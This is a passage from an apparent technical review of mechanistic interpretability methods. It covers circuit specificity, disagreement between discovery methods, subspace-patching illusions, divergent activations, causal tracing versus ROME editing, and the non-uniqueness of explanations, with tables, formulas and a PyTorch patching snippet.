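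$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after zeroing task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for task $A$ is the damage from its own circuit minus the average damage from the circuits of the other five tasks:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point. The analysis was run twice, once with heads and whole MLPs as the components and once with individual MLP neurons.

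| | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs: median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Heads and MLPs: specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons: median reuse | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Neurons: specificity gap | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLPs recur from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. The circuits overlap heavily, even between addition and science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attends to the beginning-of-text token, which suggests a general-purpose role.

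Components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits were not much more specific to their task. Li and Subramani considered only components that appeared in the circuit for every prompt of a task. Removing the components unique to one task usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its unique components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

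Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across prompts. When Li and Subramani required a neuron circuit's members to appear in 85% of the prompt circuits, no neuron circuit had appreciable reuse. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts.

The contrast between the two levels may be partly due to how much each ablation removes. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLPs, including 26 MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of these components has about 23. The circuits EAP-IG found in the two Gemma models were almost entirely MLPs (93.5% and 98.5%). Removing one of these circuits would take out most of the model's MLPs, which would probably ruin its performance on any task and prevent any gap from appearing. It would also leave too few MLPs outside the circuit for a well-matched control. At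 the neuron level, a reuse of 3.9% implies that the shared circuit contains less than 1% of the neurons. A fairer comparison would remove similar amounts of the network at both levels.

A consistent circuit isn't always necessary either. Circuits made of heads and MLPs had high reuse on Boolean logic, but removing them did little more damage than removing a random set. Accuracy on that task was only 57–72% in four of the five models, so there was less accuracy to lose. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged, which is less surprising because attention heads do much of that task in GPT-2 small.

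The results come from small models and tasks with short answers. Li and Subramani also point out that shared components don't necessarily mean the method failed, since a model may well reuse the same operations for many tasks. But a researcher who finds an MLP in an addition circuit can't conclude that it does arithmetic without testing it on other tasks.

### When discovery methods disagree

Li and Subramani compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task and model. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.23 for heads and MLPs and 0.16 for neurons. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method affected which components were in the circuit more than the choice of task did.

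Some overlap would occur by chance, and larger circuits overlap more. Cho and colleagues correct for this by comparing the overlap $J$ with $J_{\text{rand}}$, the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes:

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{rand}}}{1 - J_{\text{rand}}}$$

Two random circuits that each contain 10% of the components have an expected overlap of about 0.05. Correcting for this baseline lowers the overlap between the two methods' circuits from 0.23 to 0.19. The methods therefore agree more than chance would predict, but not by much.

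When methods disagree, the necessity test can help show which circuit to trust. EAP-IG circuits made of heads and MLPs had an average necessity of 0.56, compared with only 0.11 for RelP circuits, so removing the RelP circuits did little more harm than removing random components. This doesn't prove that the EAP-IG circuits are more trustworthy, given how many MLPs they contained. A component that both methods find is a better candidate than one found by only one of them, though both methods rely on gradient estimates and can make the same errors.

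The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB, 2025) provides datasets in which each prompt comes with matched counterfactual versions. Li and Subramani took the prompts for four of their six tasks from it. For IOI they used the version that swaps the two names' roles, and for the multiple-choice tasks the version that moves the right answer to a different letter. Researchers who use the same pairs can rule out the choice of corrupted prompt as a reason their circuits differ, but they still have to agree on the ablation and the metric.

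### Testing what a component computes

A circuit can be perfectly faithful even if the explanation of what its heads do is wrong, because faithfulness only shows where a computation happens. An explanation also predicts which changes to the prompt won't matter to a component. If a head carries only the position of the first "John", replacing its activation with one from any prompt with the same relative position should preserve the behaviour, whatever the names are.

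Guo and colleagues used this idea to study factual recall in GPT-2 small. They swapped a component's output at the final token between prompts that shared a subject (such as a person), a relation (such as "is a citizen of"), or neither. The table gives their measure of each swap's effect, the normalised squared change in the logit margin.

| Component | Nothing shared | Same subject | Same relation |
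|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.081 |
| Attention in layer 9 | 0.067 | 0.014 | Little changed |

Swapping the first MLP's output did much less damage when both prompts had the same relation, so that MLP seems to carry mainly the relation. The layer 9 attention output seems to carry mainly the subject. Neither description is complete, because some effects remained. The experiment used only 47 subjects, with 141 pairs of prompts in each condition.

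Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a stricter test of such hypotheses. As Miller and colleagues explain, it treats the model as a tree in which every path from input to output is separate. As in path patching, a researcher can then replace what a head passes along one path without affecting the others. This matters when the hypothesis is that two later components use different information from the same head.

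The main objection is the amount of computation required, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of the 12 heads in a layer or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 26¹², or roughly 10¹⁷, paths across the 12 layers, even without counting queries, keys and values separately. Miller and colleagues describe the approach as often intractable in practice and left it out of their experiments. Swaps on a few selected components, like those Guo and colleagues made, test less of the explanation but take only one run per swap.

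### A checklist in order of cost

A claim about one head usually needs at least the first five checks, and a claim to have found the circuit for a task needs all of them.

1. **Fix the claim before testing it.** Write down the component, the positions, the ablation value, the metric and the expected direction of the effect. This takes no runs.
2. **Use held-out prompts.** Measure the effect on prompts that played no part in choosing the component, with a bootstrap interval. This takes one unedited and one edited run per prompt.
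3. **Plot the effect for each prompt.** The data are already there, and the plot shows whether a few prompts account for the average.
4. **Vary the method.** Repeat the test with another ablation value and another metric. Each new replacement value takes one more run per prompt, while an extra metric takes none.
5. **Compare with matched random sets.** Use at least 199 sets for a p-value as low as 0.005, and correct for the number of components tested.
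6. **Test other tasks.** Remove the component while the model does unrelated tasks, and remove those tasks' components while it does this one. The runs are cheap, but each task needs its own prompts and its own search for components.
7. **Repeat the discovery.** Search again with a different method and with different samples of prompts, and correct the overlap for chance.
8. **Test the circuit as a whole.** Measure its faithfulness with everything else ablated, then remove subsets from both the circuit and the full model. Include a greedy search for the worst subsets, since random ones missed the largest failures in the IOI circuit.
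9. **Test the explanation.** For each important component, swap in activations from prompts that the explanation treats as equivalent, and from prompts that it treats as different. Building these prompts takes the most work, because every component needs its own set.

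## How an intervention can mislead

The checks in the previous section detect effects that come from chance, a few odd prompts, or damage that almost any ablation would do. An effect can pass all of these checks and still not support the researcher's conclusion.

### Patching a single direction

The patches so far have replaced whole activations, such as a head's output. A model may instead store a concept along one direction in an activation, meaning a fixed combination of many neurons. Researchers therefore also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $v$ is a unit vector along that direction,

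$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{target}} + (v\cdot a_{\text{source}} - v\cdot a_{\text{target}})\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace of a model's activations can change its answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but the direction is disconnected, meaning that no later component reads it. The second coordinate is dormant, meaning that it would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every prompt. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from (1, 0) into (−1, 0).

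| What the researcher patches | Result | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected coordinate | (1, 0) | No |
| Dormant coordinate | (−1, 0) | No |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | No |
| Diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | Yes |

The two activations have projections $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ onto the diagonal, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$. This gives the dormant coordinate a value it never has on a real prompt. The concept determines the size of the change, which affects the output through the dormant coordinate.

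In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the output. A search for the direction with the largest patching effect can find one that lies partly in those dimensions.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real example in the IOI circuit. They chose the layer 8 MLP at the final "to", which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it makes the model behave as if one chosen variable had changed. Here the variable was whether the correct name comes first or second, and they patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. They then repeated the search in the residual stream after layer 8.

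The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value and, in brackets, the share of answers that flipped.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the part that later computation reads | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |
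| Whole activation | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

"Later computation" means the output matrix for the MLP and the name movers' queries for the residual stream. The second is only an approximation because other components also read the residual stream.

Patching the direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP activation slightly increases it. The direction in the residual stream has a similar effect however it is tested. It is also close to the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

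Testing on held-out prompts did not reveal the problem, even though they used different names, objects and templates. When the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, DAS could find a direction with an even stronger effect, so its success doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions are a real part of how a network represents information.

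They also dispute the evidence. They reproduced the flip rates of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, but they interpret the 4% as a null result. They note that a fractional fall in logit difference can look large when little has changed. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 in a two-way choice, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. This is a fair warning about the metric, but the IOI logit difference starts at about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is substantial. Several components share the position signal, so one of them can matter without being able to flip the answer alone.

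Their criticism of a second experiment, on GPT-2 XL, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that made the model give one landmark's location when prompted about another, but they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Training may therefore have found a direction that only produces that one answer.

Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. They apply it to a toy network from the original paper, with hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$ and output $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. Everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. Yet the test keeps only a fifth of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, because the part that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a faithful direction.

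The result depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. If we first rescale it to a unit vector, as the patching formula requires, the same patch gives exactly 5. But patching along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the illusory direction in this network, also gives 5, because a single output depends on only one direction. The toy network is therefore a poor guide to the test, since the MLP's output matrix in GPT-2 small is sensitive to hundreds of directions.

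The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation should cover. The MLP might contain two signals about name position that cancel in ordinary runs, in which case the patch would change one without the other. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because the same argument would apply to almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The result with random weights supports them. Their caution seems justified for a hypothesis about what the model does on ordinary prompts.

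A patch along a direction can change the answer as a change in the concept would, even if the model doesn't use that direction to represent the concept. To support the claim that the model does use it, a researcher should also patch the whole activation and the part of the direction that reaches the output. In the code below, `v` is the direction, `target` contains the tokenised prompts, and `source_cache` comes from the matched prompts. `score` is the function from the IOI test, with `answers` set for the target prompts.

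```python
name = "blocks.8.mlp.hook_post"
W = model.W_out[8]                              # [3072, 768]
v_row = W @ torch.linalg.pinv(W) @ v            # the part that reaches the output

def patch_along(d):
    d = d / d.norm()
    def fn(x, hook):
        x = x.clone()
        gap = (source_cache[name][:, -1] - x[:, -1]) @ d
        x[:, -1] += gap[:, None] * d
        return x
    return name, fn

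def patch_all(x, hook):
    x = x.clone()
    x[:, -1] = source_cache[name][:, -1]
    return x

for hook in (patch_along(v), patch_along(v_row), (name, patch_all)):
    print(score(model.run_with_hooks(target, fwd_hooks=[hook])))
```

If only the first patch works, the direction probably relies on a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP, because earlier components can't send information around the residual stream.

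### States that no prompt produces

Many interventions produce off-distribution states, like the point (0, 1) in the two-dimensional example. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls these states divergent and examines when they matter.

Divergence is hard to avoid. Suppose all ordinary activations lie in a disc of radius $r$. A patch that takes the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found divergence in three methods that researchers use on real models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's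 reconstruction, and patching with a version of DAS.

Some divergence is harmless. If the next matrix multiplies part of a vector by zero, changing that part can't affect the matrix's output. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 0.5 makes no difference, even if 0.5 never occurs alongside the other values. Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because a change that leaves a layer's output intact can still invalidate a claim about the individual neurons inside it.

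Their example of harmful divergence is a small network with four inputs and three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)
\end{aligned}$$

The network predicts class A if the units add up to more than zero. Each class has two possible activations, and subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The intervention adds this difference to each B activation.

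| Activation | $u_1, u_2, u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both B activations into A, as expected. But in the first case it works only through $u_3$, a unit that is inactive on all four ordinary activations, so the network never reaches A this way on its own.

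A hidden pathway can also stay unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that pushes the output towards C. When the context value is 0, the patched first B activation gives A, as intended. When it is 1, the patched activation gives C, although no ordinary activation gives C at that value. A researcher who tested only at 0 would conclude that the intervention does nothing except change B to A.

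As one safeguard, they suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations and checking whether the effect survives. In the example it doesn't, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. But the check seems too strict. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint of the two A activations, and the network gives it a score of zero. Both patched activations fail the check, including the one that uses only $u_1$, a unit that is active for real A inputs.

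Their proposed remedy applies when a researcher trains the intervention, as in DAS. During training, they add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, for the distance between the patched activation $\hat h$ and a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The target is the average of real activations whose variables have the values that the patch is meant to produce:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

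In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. On synthetic data, training with a modified penalty alone reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

Grant and colleagues present this as a first step, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. A hidden pathway can still be active when the activations are closer to ordinary ones. The loss's target is also an average, which in the network above would be the same midpoint that scores zero. The loss can't help with an ordinary patch of a whole head, because that involves no training.

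An expected change in output therefore doesn't show that the patched run used the model's normal mechanism. Comparing later activations in the patched run with those on real prompts that have the same answer would give better evidence. A neuron that is active only in the patched run, like $u_3$, is a warning sign. Repeating the patch in varied contexts also helps, though no finite set of contexts can rule out every hidden effect.

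### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues reasoned that the layer where an experiment locates a fact is the natural place to change it. They chose where to apply their editing method, ROME, using causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores clean activations. ROME makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

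Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption one fact at a time. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the answer's probability tracing restored at a given layer, using windows of five MLPs. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers in separate edits, and scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability:

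$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

The correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero in most other layers. It should be positive if facts are easiest to edit where tracing locates them. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

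These figures are less dramatic than they look. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a different method that locates facts by zeroing activations.

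They also tried to bring editing closer to tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer that the model gave under noise, and forcing the right answer when the subject was noisy. They used four editing methods, two of which spread the change over five layers. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most reliably when they forced the right answer from a noisy subject, the task most like tracing.

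The editing results don't show that causal tracing is wrong about where facts are stored, because an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. There are independent reasons to doubt the details of tracing, though, such as the effects of noise and of wide windows that Zhang and Nanda found.

Hase and colleagues prefer the interpretation that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing measures which activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing measures which weights a researcher can change to override it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do.

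Makelov and colleagues describe a mechanism that fits this interpretation. They found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction in the MLP. That direction depends heavily on a disconnected part, and when they removed that part, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the MLP helped recall the original fact. This is legitimate if the goal is to change the model's answer.

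A strong tracing effect at a layer doesn't show that it is the best layer to edit, so the researcher should try the same edit at other layers and compare the results, including whether the edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves related facts unchanged. A successful edit also doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. Evidence of storage has to come from the unedited weights, for example from testing whether removing the MLP's normal contribution at the subject impairs recall of that fact more than of others.

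### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when an explanation passes every test, a different one might pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every alternative.

Their main example is an MLP trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Different sequences of logical steps can compute XOR. The network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. An explanation has to identify which steps the network uses and where it performs them.

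They first searched for circuits. For every possible subset of the network's parts, they removed the rest and checked whether the subset still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each neuron so that its activations were consistent with the gate's values. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they swapped those neurons' activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. 159 matches passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

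The total of more than 45,000 probably overstates the number of interesting alternatives. The circuit search didn't require every part to be necessary, so some of the 85 circuits are likely to be smaller circuits with unnecessary parts added. A minimality test would reject those, but it would not remove the disagreement between the two algorithms, because each had matches that passed every intervention.

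Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit search, and from 8 to 3,700 with the method that started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had just one interpretation of one circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates.

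These are toy networks without attention, and nobody can search a language model in the same way. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also only three neurons wide, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-2. A language model must handle far more varied inputs, which may rule out many of the alternatives, but Méloux and colleagues are right that someone would need to demonstrate this.

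Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. If the aim is to predict or control the model's behaviour, two explanations that do this equally well may both be good enough. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to say which steps the network carries out, incompatible explanations can't all be right. Choosing the smallest doesn't always decide between them, because several can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm.

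When a circuit passes a test, its components are sufficient under that test, but other circuits might pass too, and other descriptions might fit the same circuit. To claim more, a researcher has to develop at least one serious alternative and find an experiment for which the two hypotheses predict different results. Wang and colleagues did this for the S-inhibition heads by building prompts that separated the repeated word from its position.
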